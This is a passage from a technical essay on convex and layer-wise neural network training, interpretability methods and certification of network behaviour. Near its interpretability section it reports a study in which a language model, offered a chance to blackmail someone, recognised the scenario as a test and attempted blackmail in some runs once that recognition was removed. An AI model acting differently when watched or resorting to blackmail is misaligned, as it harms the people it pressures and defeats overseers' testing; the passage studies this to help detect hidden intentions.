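| These layers alone | 41.1 | 68.0 | 76.9 |
| Freeze them all, train the rest | 72.9 | 69.9 | 76.1 |
| Freeze all but the top 4 of them | – | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Freeze all but the top 8 of them | – | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Train every layer | 79.9 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

When the lowest 11 layers were frozen, all the layers above them added only 1.9 points. Unfreezing the top eight of those 11 recovered most of the lost performance. With 21 layers frozen, the additional depth made the network slightly worse. The frozen layers had been trained jointly with one another, so the damage came only from training them without the layers above.

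The corrections can be small. The weights of the lower layers before and after correction had an average correlation between 0.93 and 0.97. But the runs behind this figure included a penalty that kept the new weights close to the old ones. These results show that good weights exist near those that partial training finds, but ordinary training might move further away.

### Greedy training on ImageNet

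However, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018) concluded in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* that an image network can reach high accuracy without its layers learning jointly.

The method trains each new layer as the bottom of a small temporary network. In the simplest version, only averaging and a linear classifier sit above the new layer, so the temporary network has one hidden layer. The other versions add one or two convolutional layers between the new layer and the averaging, for a total of two or three hidden layers. After training, the method freezes the new layer, discards the layers above it and repeats the process for the next layer. In the last round, it keeps the layers above as part of the finished model.

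Belilovsky and colleagues prove that adding a layer need not raise the training error if the layer keeps the image resolution unchanged. The new layer can copy the old one's output, because a ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The optimiser only has to start from that copy and keep the best weights it finds. This is the weakest of the error-decrease guarantees, and it does not explain the accuracies in the next table.

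The table compares their networks on ImageNet with networks trained end to end. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Training | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | End-to-end | 56.5 | 79.1 |
| 8 greedy steps | Greedy, one hidden layer | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| 8 greedy steps | Greedy, two hidden layers | 65.7 | 86.3 |
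| 8 greedy steps | Greedy, three hidden layers | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| VGG-11 | Greedy, three hidden layers | 67.6 | 88.0 |
| VGG-11 | End-to-end | 67.9 | 88.0 |
| VGG-13 | End-to-end | 69.9 | 89.3 |
| VGG-19 | End-to-end | 72.9 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-152 | End-to-end | 78.3 | 94.1 |

The two VGG-11 rows are the fairest comparison, since the architecture and number of epochs are the same. Greedy training lowered top-1 accuracy by 0.3 points and left top-5 accuracy unchanged. Other alternatives to backpropagation had done far worse on ImageNet. Feedback alignment, for example, reached 6.6% accuracy, while ordinary training of the same network reached 50.9%.

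### Why the two findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the auxiliary networks. In the three-hidden-layer version, each new layer trains jointly with two more layers above it, so it receives some backward correction before it is frozen, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li do not count the method as layer-wise training. Their experiments correspond to the one-hidden-layer version, which scored 11.6 points lower on ImageNet than the three-hidden-layer version.

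Belilovsky and colleagues also found signs that the simplest version is too greedy. They measured how accurately a linear classifier could label CIFAR-10 images from each layer's output. With one-hidden-layer problems, accuracy rose fastest in the early layers but levelled off at a lower value. With deeper auxiliary networks, it rose more slowly but ended higher, even though training no longer directly optimized for linear separability. This is consistent with the idea that layers fitted too closely to an immediate classifier are less useful to later layers.

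Width may matter too. The greedy ImageNet networks built in eight steps, unlike the greedy VGG-11, started with 128 or 256 feature maps and doubled the number whenever they reduced the resolution. Allen-Zhu and Li saw progress stop early at a width of 64. A wide layer can hold useful features alongside contaminated ones. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Belilovsky and colleagues trained each layer with 128 feature maps, then removed half of them before adding the next layer. The resulting network reached 87.6% accuracy, against 87.5% for an end-to-end network of the same final size, so in this case the extra width was needed only during training.

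Finally, the two teams compared greedy training with different baselines. AlexNet and VGG-11 are shallow by later standards, so their lower layers have few layers above to correct them. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, end-to-end training beat the simplest greedy method by only 1.4 points, 89.7% to 88.3%. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 beat the best single greedy network by 8.6 points. Belilovsky and colleagues believed that layer-wise learning could extend to residual connections and much deeper networks, but left this for later work. Their "no" holds for networks of about 11 layers, provided that a few layers at a time can still learn together.

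### Training transformers in blocks

Recent work tries to avoid inherited mistakes by changing what each layer has to learn. Li, Teh and Pascanu (2025), in *NoProp*, borrow an idea from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Their network for classifying images works as follows:

1. Represent each class by a list of numbers, the label's embedding.
2. Train each block of layers to predict the correct embedding from the image and a noisy copy of that embedding. Different blocks get different amounts of noise.
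3. To classify a new image, start with pure noise. Pass it through the blocks in order, each of which moves it towards the label that the block predicts.

The noisy labels can be made in advance, so no block needs another's output during training, and a bad block cannot spoil the training of the next. But the network loses much of what depth normally provides. Li and colleagues write that their method, which they tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, does not learn hierarchical representations in the usual sense, because the user decides beforehand what the intermediate layers will represent.

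Shing, Koyama and Akiba (2025), in *DiffusionBlocks*, apply the same principle to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's layers add corrections to their input, as in a residual network, and these corrections resemble the steps of a diffusion model. The method divides the layers into blocks and assigns each block a range of noise levels. Writing x for the input, y for the target and σ for the noise level, each block f minimises the average loss between

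f(x, y + σ·noise) and y

over its own range. The ranges are chosen so that every block handles an equal share of the training noise. Memory use falls roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, because only one block needs gradients at a time.

The table compares the converted transformers with the originals. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and MAUVE measures how similar generated text is to real text.

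| Model and dataset | Layers | Blocks | Measure | End-to-end | Block-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 12 | 3 | Accuracy in % (higher is better) | 60.25 | 59.30 |
| Diffusion transformer, ImageNet | 24 | 3 | FID on test images (lower is better) | 12.09 | 10.63 |
| Masked diffusion model, text8 | 12 | 3 | Bits per character (lower is better) | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Llama-2-style model, 1 Billion Words | 12 | 4 | MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
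| Llama-2-style model, OpenWebText | 12 | 4 | MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Block-wise training roughly matched end-to-end training and sometimes did better. Forward-Forward, an earlier method without backpropagation, reached only 7.85% accuracy with the vision transformer. The models were small, with at most 24 layers, and Shing and colleagues list larger ones as future work. The language results are also hard to interpret, because conversion turns a model that predicts the next token into one that removes noise, so the two versions differ in more than how they were trained. Shing and colleagues scored generated text because they could not easily compute ordinary perplexity, the standard measure for language models.

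The classification baselines were also modest. On CIFAR-100, using NoProp's architecture, NoProp reached 46.1%, DiffusionBlocks 46.9% and backpropagation 47.8%. The wide ResNets in the freezing experiments reached nearly 80% on the same dataset. The CIFAR-100 comparison is therefore little evidence of whether block-wise training could match end-to-end training on a strong network.

Shing and colleagues used a simplified version of the method to test how the number of blocks affects the 24-layer image generator. End-to-end training gave an FID of 12.09 (lower is better). Two blocks gave 9.90, three gave 11.11 and four gave 11.90, but six blocks of four layers each gave 14.43. They attribute the decline in quality to the smaller capacity of each block. Every block works from the original input and receives only a noisy estimate of the answer from the previous block, so it cannot build on features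 that earlier blocks have extracted. Within a block, the layers still train jointly and can correct one another. The good results therefore come from training several layers together, and they do not show that single layers can do without correction.

### Where convexity would come in

None of these methods trains its hidden layers by solving convex subproblems. Belilovsky and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent on auxiliary networks with one to three hidden layers, and DiffusionBlocks also trains its blocks with gradients. NoProp's squared loss is convex in a block's output but not in the weights of the block's several layers.

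A convex solver could in principle replace gradient descent in the simplest version of greedy training, where each problem has one hidden layer. Pilanci and Ergen's program solves similar problems exactly, but it takes too much computation for images of this size. Belilovsky and colleagues prove that if each of J layers comes within ε of its subproblem's solution, and no layer magnifies differences in its input, the final features differ from those of a perfect greedy procedure by an amount of order J²ε. Better solvers would therefore bring the network closer to the best greedy network, which in Allen-Zhu and Li's example is the one with x3 in its first feature.

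## Whether analysable training makes a network understandable

Premise 3 of the argument for convex layers is that analysable training yields a function people can understand. The linear model with 100,000 genetic measurements shows that this is not true of every convex method, but it could be true of some. For instance, if a theorem describes the optimum of a training problem, we know something about the weights before looking at them.

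### Weights that follow from the data

In *Black Boxes and Looking Glasses*, Zeger and Pilanci (2024) derive such a description for networks that use the absolute value |z| as their activation function instead of the ReLU. Their "deep narrow network" is a sum of chains. The first layer of each chain adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs and takes the absolute value. Each later layer rescales the single number it receives, adds another constant and takes the absolute value again. Training penalises the absolute size of the weights.

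They prove that this training problem is equivalent to a Lasso, a well-known convex problem, which minimises

½‖Az + ξ − y‖² + β·Σⱼ|zⱼ|.

Each column of A holds the values of one candidate feature on the training examples, z holds the features' weights, and ξ is a constant. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The candidates form a finite list that depends only on the training inputs.

For a two-layer network with a single input, the candidates are the V-shaped functions |x − xⱼ|, each with its corner at a training example xⱼ. Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, 0 and 1. As β shrinks to zero, the solution approaches |x|, whose corner is at the middle example. One could know before training that some optimal network bends only at these three inputs.

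A third layer adds mirror images. With training examples at 1 and 3, one candidate is

||x − 1| − 2|.

With one input, the graph of one candidate is a W that touches zero at 3 and −1. The point −1 is the mirror image of 3 about 1, and there may be no training example there. With several inputs, each candidate is proportional to the distance from x to the nearer of two parallel planes. The first-layer weights are at right angles to differences between training examples, or to differences between examples and the averages or mirror images of other examples. The output of a four-layer network can also bend at mirror images of mirror images, and each further layer allows two more levels of reflection.

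With layer-wise convex training, someone who finds a bend at −1 can trace it to the examples at 1 and 3, whereas in an ordinary network it might be left over from the random starting weights. But tracing a weight to its source doesn't explain what the weight means. Zeger and Pilanci suggest treating the planes as concepts and the network as a measure of how close an input is to each concept. With 768 inputs, though, fixing the direction of a plane takes 767 differences between examples, and a person would have to work out what hundreds of examples have in common. The sum of many such features is even harder to interpret, and it may not be symmetric even though each feature is.

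The list of candidates is also very long. For a three-layer network and N examples with d inputs each, the upper bound on its length is of order (Nd)ᵈ, which is 10⁴⁰ for 1,000 examples with 10 inputs. Zeger and Pilanci call this an overestimate because many candidates are duplicates or zero. They have a full list only for networks of up to three layers.

Their experiments offer limited support. They trained networks of three, four and five layers on artificial data, and the learned functions bent at training examples and their mirror images. But they had first solved a simplified version of the Lasso and used its solution to set the starting values of one neuron in each layer. The experiments therefore show that training can preserve such a solution, but not that it would find one.

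In a second test, networks learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using lists of numbers that language models had computed from the text. Plots of their outputs resembled the predicted shapes. Part of this resemblance comes from the architecture and would appear however poor the training, because |x·w + b|, and anything computed from it alone, is symmetric about the plane where x·w + b = 0. Bends at training examples are better evidence for the theory than symmetry. Zeger and Pilanci list the activation function and the type of penalty as limitations. They expect similar symmetries in ReLU networks but leave the proof to future work.

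### A stated goal for each layer

Backpropagation gives a hidden layer no target of its own. Duan, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *On Kernel Method-Based Connectionist Models and Supervised Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, argue that this is why users have to treat networks as black boxes, since they cannot tell which layer is to blame for a poor result. They replace each neuron with a kernel machine, which computes

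f(x) = α₁·k(x₁, x) + … + α_N·k(x_N, x) + b.

The kernel k measures how similar x is to each of the N training examples. The experiments used a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Each hidden layer then has an explicit goal. The similarity between its representations of any two training examples should be 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they do not. Suppose a layer gives two pictures of a 4 a similarity of 0.9, and a 4 and a 9 a similarity of 0.6. The errors are 0.1 and 0.6, so the user can see that this layer separates 4s from 9s poorly.

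Duan and colleagues prove that, with two classes, a kernel machine as the output layer and some further conditions, a hidden layer that meets the goal exactly is the best possible one for the whole network. A greedy method can therefore aim for such a layer without knowing the weights above it. But the theorem does not cover a layer that only comes close, and with a Gaussian kernel the similarity of two examples never reaches 0. The layer nearest to the goal might not be the most useful one, so a greedy method could still make the kind of mistake that Allen-Zhu and Li describe.

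To support their claim of transparency, Duan and colleagues show pictures of the similarities between handwritten digits. The pictures have no pattern before training, but afterwards digits of the same class form clear blocks, which are sharper in the second hidden layer than in the first. On MNIST, the greedy network with two hidden layers misclassified 1.56% of the test images, compared with 3.66% for the same kind of network trained with backpropagation and 1.58% for the best ordinary network in the comparison.

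These pictures can locate a fault, but they show only which examples a layer treats as alike, not why. If a layer recognised cows by the grass behind them, its similarities on the training photographs could still look perfect. The transparency comes from giving each layer a goal that a person can state, which one could do with any training method. It doesn't come from convexity, because Duan and colleagues fitted the layers with Adam.

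### The same answer every time

Analysable training can also make results reproducible. Ordinary training starts from random weights, and different starts usually lead to different networks. Anyone who studies the weights then has to work out which patterns come from the data and which come from the random start. If the training problem has a unique solution and the solver finds it, the weights depend only on the data. Fixing the random seed also makes training repeatable, but the weights still depend on the random start.

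Suppose two thermometers always agree, and a linear model predicts the temperature they show from both readings. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from weights of 2 and −0.4 ends at 1.7 and −0.7, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a higher reading on the second thermometer means a lower temperature. With a tiny penalty on the squared weights, the solution is unique and both weights are almost exactly 0.5.

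The two weights are equal because swapping the thermometers changes neither the data nor the penalty. The swapped solution must therefore also be optimal, and since there is only one optimal solution, the swap must leave it unchanged. In general, a model with a unique optimum has every symmetry that its data and penalty share, so someone interpreting the model can rely on those symmetries.

Convexity alone does not make a network understandable, because a convex problem can have many solutions. The Lasso penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for weights of 1 and 0, or any other non-negative pair that sums to 1. Zeger and Pilanci acknowledge that their Lasso problems may not have unique solutions. The penalty keeps their networks sparse, but which features a network uses can still depend on the solver.

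A unique solution removes only one obstacle to understanding a network. The penalised genetic model has exactly one optimum, so every run would reproduce the same 100,000 weights. This makes individual weights worth studying, because the findings will still apply after retraining, but researchers would still have to work out what each of the 100,000 represents.

### Optimal and still unreadable

The SVM with a Gaussian kernel, an image recognition method that was compared with the Basis Learner, shows that a model can be trained optimally and still be hard to understand. Training it is a convex problem, and it predicts with a kernel machine of the kind that Duan and colleagues stack. The proof that training is optimal doesn't shorten the calculation behind each prediction. With 12,000 training images, following one prediction by hand could mean comparing the new image with thousands of others,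 pixel by pixel, and adding up the weighted similarities.

The Basis Learner's best network for recognising convex shapes had one layer of linear units, one layer of products and an output layer fitted by a convex solver. The whole network is a quadratic function of 784 pixels, which is among the simplest kinds of non-linear function, but it can have about 308,000 quadratic terms when multiplied out. In its original form it has up to 150 linear units with 784 weights each, or up to 117,600 weights in the first layer alone. Someone could write the function down exactly and still be unable to explain how it distinguishes convex shapes from others.

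Rudin's list of three rules is readable because its inputs are meaningful and a penalty keeps it short. Both models lack these features. A convex method can have them, and a Lasso with a dozen named inputs may be easy to read, but a dozen named inputs would make a non-convex model easier to read too.

### The dispute over "inscrutable matrices"

Perhaps no choice of model would make a difficult task easy to follow. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues this in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and others. They had described deep networks as giant inscrutable matrices and suggested, or at least implied, that researchers should look for a more legible type of system.

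The post's author mainly argues that most of the difficulty comes from the domain a model trains on. A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent much of what people write about, and people write about nearly everything. Any other kind of model with the same accuracy would need equally rich representations, so it would also be hard to interpret at first. The author adds that every known route to general intelligence, including the brain, relies on huge numbers of simple connected units, and that matrices are the easiest version to study. A researcher can copy a network's weights and inspect every number, which would be far harder with living neurons or analogue hardware.

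One commenter replied that the argument undermines itself. If interpretability succeeds, it recovers the algorithm that a group of neurons carries out, and one could then replace those neurons with ordinary code. A readable version of the network must therefore exist, and people might have built it directly. The author answered that a readable version may exist but be impossible to find without first training a network. For example, any ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, but nobody could expect to find that tree with the usual methods for training trees. The tree might not be readable either, since a network with 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns and the tree may need a leaf for each.

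In the debate over whether deliberate design could have worked, a critic pointed to chess, where programmers' hand-written rules for evaluating positions were reasonably successful until neural networks replaced them. The example shows that readable systems can make some progress on a hard task, but their replacement by neural networks also supports the author's side.

Other commenters questioned whether the domain is the whole explanation. One agreed that no inherently interpretable model was likely to work, but objected that networks add their own difficulties. One such difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several unrelated features. The author conceded that the post had made interpretation sound too easy. Several people proposed building systems from separate modules with narrow channels between them, such as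 one module that predicts the world and another that judges outcomes. Each module might still be hard to interpret, but people would know its purpose. The author supported such efforts but had doubts about how far they could go.

The replies suggest that the task sets a minimum complexity that no accurate model can avoid, and that the architecture and training method add more. Convex training could reduce the added complexity, for instance by removing leftovers from random initialisation or selecting fewer units, but it cannot lower the minimum. The minimum for predicting arrests in Broward County turned out to be about three rules, so a complicated model was unnecessary. The minimum for predicting all kinds of text is presumably far higher, though nobody knows how much of current models' complexity exceeds it.

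### Layers with a built-in meaning

Designers can restrict what each layer does instead of changing how training works. To design a white-box transformer, they start from a coding objective, which rewards compact representations of the data, and derive each layer's operations as approximate steps towards it. One step compresses the representation, much as attention does in an ordinary transformer, and the next makes it sparser. Every layer then has a stated purpose, but end-to-end training still sets the weights, and a reader can't tell from the purpose what any particular learned direction represents.

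A different restriction is to allow only non-negative weights. With an activation function that never falls as its input rises, such as the ReLU, the network becomes monotone, meaning that raising an input can never lower the output. Its units can add evidence but never cancel it, which makes their contributions easier to attribute. Many functions are not monotone, however. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, get around this by splitting a trained ReLU network f into two monotone networks g and h, with

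f = g − h.

The split uses the same rule for ReLUs as the layer-wise SVM of Berrada and colleagues, but applies it to the network's inputs instead of one layer's weights. For example, a unit that computes max{2x₁ − 3x₂, 0} for non-negative inputs can be written as g − h, where g = max{2x₁, 3x₂} and h = 3x₂. When both inputs are 1, the original unit outputs 0, as it would for an empty image. The split shows that evidence of size 3 outweighed evidence of size 2.

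Both g and h are convex in the inputs, but this does not make the training problem convex. For example, the loss of the small network w2·max{w1·x, 0} is not convex in w1, even though the network is convex in x whenever w2 is positive. Zimmermann and Loho start from networks trained in the ordinary way and leave their predictions unchanged.

They use the split to make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. In tests on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs whose objects have known outlines, the brightest point of their best map fell on the object in 93.8% of cases, against 88.7% for the best existing method. An older method, LayerCAM, did better on a test that removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks how quickly the prediction weakens. It scored 0.317, against 0.300 for the best split map. The best setting of the split method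 also varied by measure.

The split is also hard to use in deep networks because, without cancellation, the values and gradients of g and h grow enormously from layer to layer. Zimmermann and Loho therefore shift the activations and subtract part of the gradients, so the maps come from modified gradients rather than those of g itself.

As a proof of concept, Zimmermann and Loho also trained small networks on MNIST directly as differences of two such functions, g and h. When h received an inverted copy of the image, g responded to strokes that were present and h to strokes that were missing. This comes closer to an explanation that a person could use, such as "this is a 3 and not an 8 because the left side is open", than a saliency map, which shows where the evidence is in the image but not how the network interprets it.

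### Taking ordinary networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the algorithms that a trained network uses, without changing the network's architecture or training. In a recent example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the concepts that a language model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

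A transformer carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer at every position in the text. The last layer turns this list into a score for each token, a word or part of a word. The new method, the Jacobian lens, estimates what the numbers in a middle layer would make the model say:

1. For one prompt and one position, calculate how a small change in the middle layer's numbers would change the final layer's numbers, at that position and later ones. To first order, a matrix describes this effect.
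2. Average these matrices over many positions and 1,000 prompts. Call the result J.
3. To read a list of numbers h from that layer, multiply it by J and convert the result into token scores with the model's own output matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the word's role in one sentence. Like the neural tangent kernel, the lens relies on a linear approximation, but it approximates the effect of activations in a trained network rather than the effect of weights during training.

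When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The readouts from its middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and "thoughts" and "consciousness", though none of these words appeared in its answer.

A plausible readout could still be a coincidence, so the team also changed the representations. The lens associates a direction in the residual stream with every token. In one experiment, the model had to work out how many legs a certain animal has, and "spider" was active in its middle layers. The team swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything at right angles to those two directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The Decoder's article *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a similar swap of "France" for "China", which changed the model's answers about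 capital, language, continent and currency at once. Several calculations therefore use the same representation.

The team calls the combinations of a few lens directions the "J-space". When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but it could no longer reason in several steps, summarise or compose rhymes. According to The Decoder, it continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish while calling the language French.

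The findings also led to the prediction that if a model reasons with representations of text it might produce, training that changes what it would produce should change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to respond with ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations without interruptions, where it had received no such training. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

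Nobody trained these models with convex subproblems or had a proof about where training would end, so convexity is not necessary to find out how a network reaches some of its answers. Zeger and Pilanci prove that, for a special architecture with enough units, one can build an optimal network from a Lasso solution, while the swaps provide evidence about a few calculations in a model that millions of people could use.

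The lens does not read most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. In roughly the first third of the layers, its readouts are mostly noise. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the team explores extensions to longer phrases. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, including those used for routine work such as producing grammatical sentences. *No Space Like J-Space*, a commentary on the paper, puts the typical number of concepts in the J-space at about 25 at a time and cites the neuroscientist Dehaene's estimate that only about six are distinct because many overlap.

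*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that experiments on language models are very hard to control and that the paper by Gurnee and colleagues is unlikely ever to pass peer review. Its main objection is to using the J-space as a measure of consciousness, about which Gurnee and colleagues take no position. That objection does not affect the swap experiments, which test whether a representation changes the model's answer. *J-Space*, an independent write-up, sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model, so outsiders can check at least part of the method.

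The gaps in the lens matter more than its successes when checking a model for hidden intentions. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, the readouts included "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the scenario as a test. When the team removed those representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. The lens revealed something that was not apparent from the model's answers. But it covers only part of what the network computes, so a concept may be present in the model even if the corresponding word is missing from the readout.

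## Whether such networks are easier to certify

Premise 4 of the argument for convex layers is that analysable training yields a function people can certify. This could be true even if premise 3 is false. The genetic model, for example, was unreadable, yet its prediction had a provable limit. However, that limit came from the model being linear, and a linear model with random weights has one too.

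### Proofs about training and proofs about behaviour

A training certificate shows that the objective is within some ε of its lowest possible value. A behaviour certificate shows that for every input in a stated set, the output stays within stated limits. The duality gap of a convex solver is a training certificate. So is the test by Yeganegi and colleagues, which compares a trained network with complete alternatives. They rate a network red if a fixed reference model still has a lower loss, yellow if the network has caught up with the reference but some constructed alternative does better, and green if no alternative in the chosen set does better by more than a tolerance. They distinguish this test from robustness verification, which concerns predictions, and say that claims about the network's real task need further evidence.

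A perfect training certificate is compatible with terrible behaviour. Suppose there are seven training inputs, evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and the label of each is |x|. The idealised Basis Learner adds layers until its polynomial fits all seven points, which happens at degree six:

p(x) = 3.7x² − 6.75x⁴ + 4.05x⁶.

The loss is zero, so no other weights could do better. But at x = 2, x⁶ is 64 and the network outputs 166. A network with two ReLUs that computes max{x, 0} + max{−x, 0} also fits the seven training points exactly, and it outputs 2 there. Both networks have the same training certificate. Conversely, a network that always outputs 0.5 provably stays between 0 and 1 on every input, however badly it fits the data.

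A proof that training found the best weights for a fixed dataset does not verify the network, because verification fixes the weights and searches for the worst input. Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, note that a description of the network that is convex in its inputs would be very useful for verification, since a solver's answer would then be conclusive. Convex training provides convexity only in the weights.

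### How a verifier bounds the output

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. In the two-ReLU network above, with x between −1 and 1, both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so the method computes a range of [0, 1] for each ReLU's output and [0, 2] for their sum. The true range of the sum is [0, 1], because the network computes |x|. The computed range is valid but too wide, since the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, which means they cannot both output 1. In a deep network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide, and the excess can grow quickly.

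A convex relaxation keeps track of the shared input. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. In the example, the outputs of the two units are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 for every x, so the relaxation recovers the true range. Finding the bound means solving a linear program. Semidefinite relaxations, which also constrain products of the variables, take more computation and can be tighter. Convex optimisation is central to certifying networks, but these methods use only the final weights and work just as well on a network trained by gradient descent.

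If the relaxed bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into one case where a particular unit is on and one where it is off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. Mixed-integer programming searches these cases and skips those that a relaxed bound already rules out. In the worst case it can't skip many, and 50 undecided units have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

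### The worst case is hard even for one hidden layer

A small construction shows why nobody expects a method that is always fast. Take a list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and the network

f(x) = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| − |a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ|,

with every input between −1 and 1. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so this is a network with one hidden layer of 2n + 2 units. Its output never exceeds n. It reaches n only if every input is 1 or −1 and the weighted sum is zero, in which case the signs divide the list into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a division exists is a classic NP-complete problem. A fast method for deciding whether the output always stays below n would solve it.

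For the list 1, 2, 3, the inputs (1, 1, −1) give an output of 3, since 1 + 2 = 3. The list 1, 1, 3 cannot be divided into two parts with equal sums, and its highest output is 8/3. The triangle relaxation cannot prove that the output stays below 3, because at x = (0, 0, 0) it allows each of the first three terms to be as large as 1. Splitting on the signs of the three inputs and of the weighted sum gives 16 linear programs, which together prove this bound.

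Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a stated limit is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer. Once someone has found such an input, anyone can confirm it by running the network. But some networks that respect the limit have no short proof that they do, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not.

Pilanci and Ergen's convex program returns networks of this type, with one hidden layer of ReLUs. It provides a proof that the weights are optimal, but it doesn't make the networks easier to verify.

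Polynomial networks do not escape either. The polynomial

(x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)² + (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)²

has degree four, and its minimum is zero exactly when the list has an equal division. Minimising polynomials of degree four is therefore NP-hard, and the Basis Learner reaches that degree with its fourth hidden layer.

Certification is easier for networks of degree two in one important case. An algorithm can efficiently find the lowest value of a quadratic function within a given Euclidean distance of a point, even if the function is not convex. The Basis Learner's best network for recognising convex shapes is a quadratic function of the pixels, so one could compute exactly how far, in Euclidean distance, an image must move before its classification changes. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the problem is hard again, and the same argument proves this with the quadratic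 −x₁² − … − xₙ² + (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)². The Euclidean case is easy because the degree is low, so it would be just as easy if gradient descent had set the weights.

### Putting the worst case into the training problem

Convex training is more useful when the training problem includes the property to be certified. That property is usually robustness to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input chosen to alter the prediction. Standard adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting the weights to withstand the attack. It finds attacks by following gradients, which may miss the most damaging change, so withstanding these attacks doesn't prove that the network is robust to others.

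Bai and colleagues replace the attack with a calculation. They allow each input coordinate to change by up to ε and add a constraint to the activation-pattern program. For every training example x and every hidden unit, the unit's weights v must satisfy

|x·v| ≥ ε‖v‖₁,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. No permitted change can then switch the unit on or off. The network is therefore linear throughout the box of permitted changes around each training example, and the worst change has a formula. For labels y of 1 and −1 and the hinge loss, the worst-case loss is

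max{0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖g‖₁},

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This expression is convex in the unknowns, so a solver can minimise it.

In the example with training inputs 1 and −1, the constraint with ε = 0.2 prevents both units of the network 0.9·|x| from changing state within 0.2 of either input. The lowest output on the intervals [0.8, 1.2] and [−1.2, −0.8] is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which certifies that the hinge loss is at most 0.28 on both. But the constraint also makes the network less flexible. If there were another training input at 0.1, every unit without a bias would have to satisfy 0.1·|v| ≥ 0.2·|v|, which is possible only if v = 0. Because the constraint can rule out good networks, the program's optimum is only an upper bound on the lowest achievable worst-case loss.

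In practice Bai and colleagues again sample the activation patterns, which weakens the training certificate. The robustness proof still holds, because every unit the solver can use must satisfy the constraint. But it covers only boxes around the training examples, so a new image outside them has no guarantee.

They tested the method on 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 numbers each, with networks of at most 72 hidden units. A network trained in the standard way classified 79.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 45.6% of attacked ones. Convex adversarial training was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images than adversarial training by gradient descent. It also beat two earlier methods that use convex relaxations to bound the worst-case loss but leave the training problem non-convex. The better of these reached 74.1% on unaltered images and 58.7% on attacked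 ones. Because these accuracies measure resistance to particular attacks, they are evidence of robustness on new images but not proof.

Pallage and Lesage-Landry aim at a different kind of error, in which the training data as a whole differ from what the network will meet. They minimise the average error under the worst distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. This distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, like moving one pile of earth into the shape of another. For the absolute error, with the activation patterns fixed beforehand, the problem becomes

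minimise (average training error) + ε × (size of the weights),

where ε is the permitted distance. A second version of their theory bounds the average error on new examples from the same source. If no single error can exceed E, then with 3,000 examples the average error on new data is, with 95% confidence, at most the training error plus about 0.14·E. That may be useful for planning, but it does not limit the error on any particular input, and Pallage and Lesage-Landry acknowledge that such guarantees may be hard to use in practice.

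Pallage and Lesage-Landry's program can also include physical rules as hard constraints. In their main application, predicting the hourly energy use of buildings in Montréal, the solver requires predictions to be nonnegative for every training example. This greatly reduced the number of negative predictions on test data, but the proof does not rule them out. After training, the researchers run a separate mixed-integer program to find out how unstable the network can be near a given input. Convex training did not remove the need for this combinatorial search, even though their models had fewer than 300 hidden units.

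Yin and Lesage-Landry come closest to a certificate for all inputs. They penalise an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

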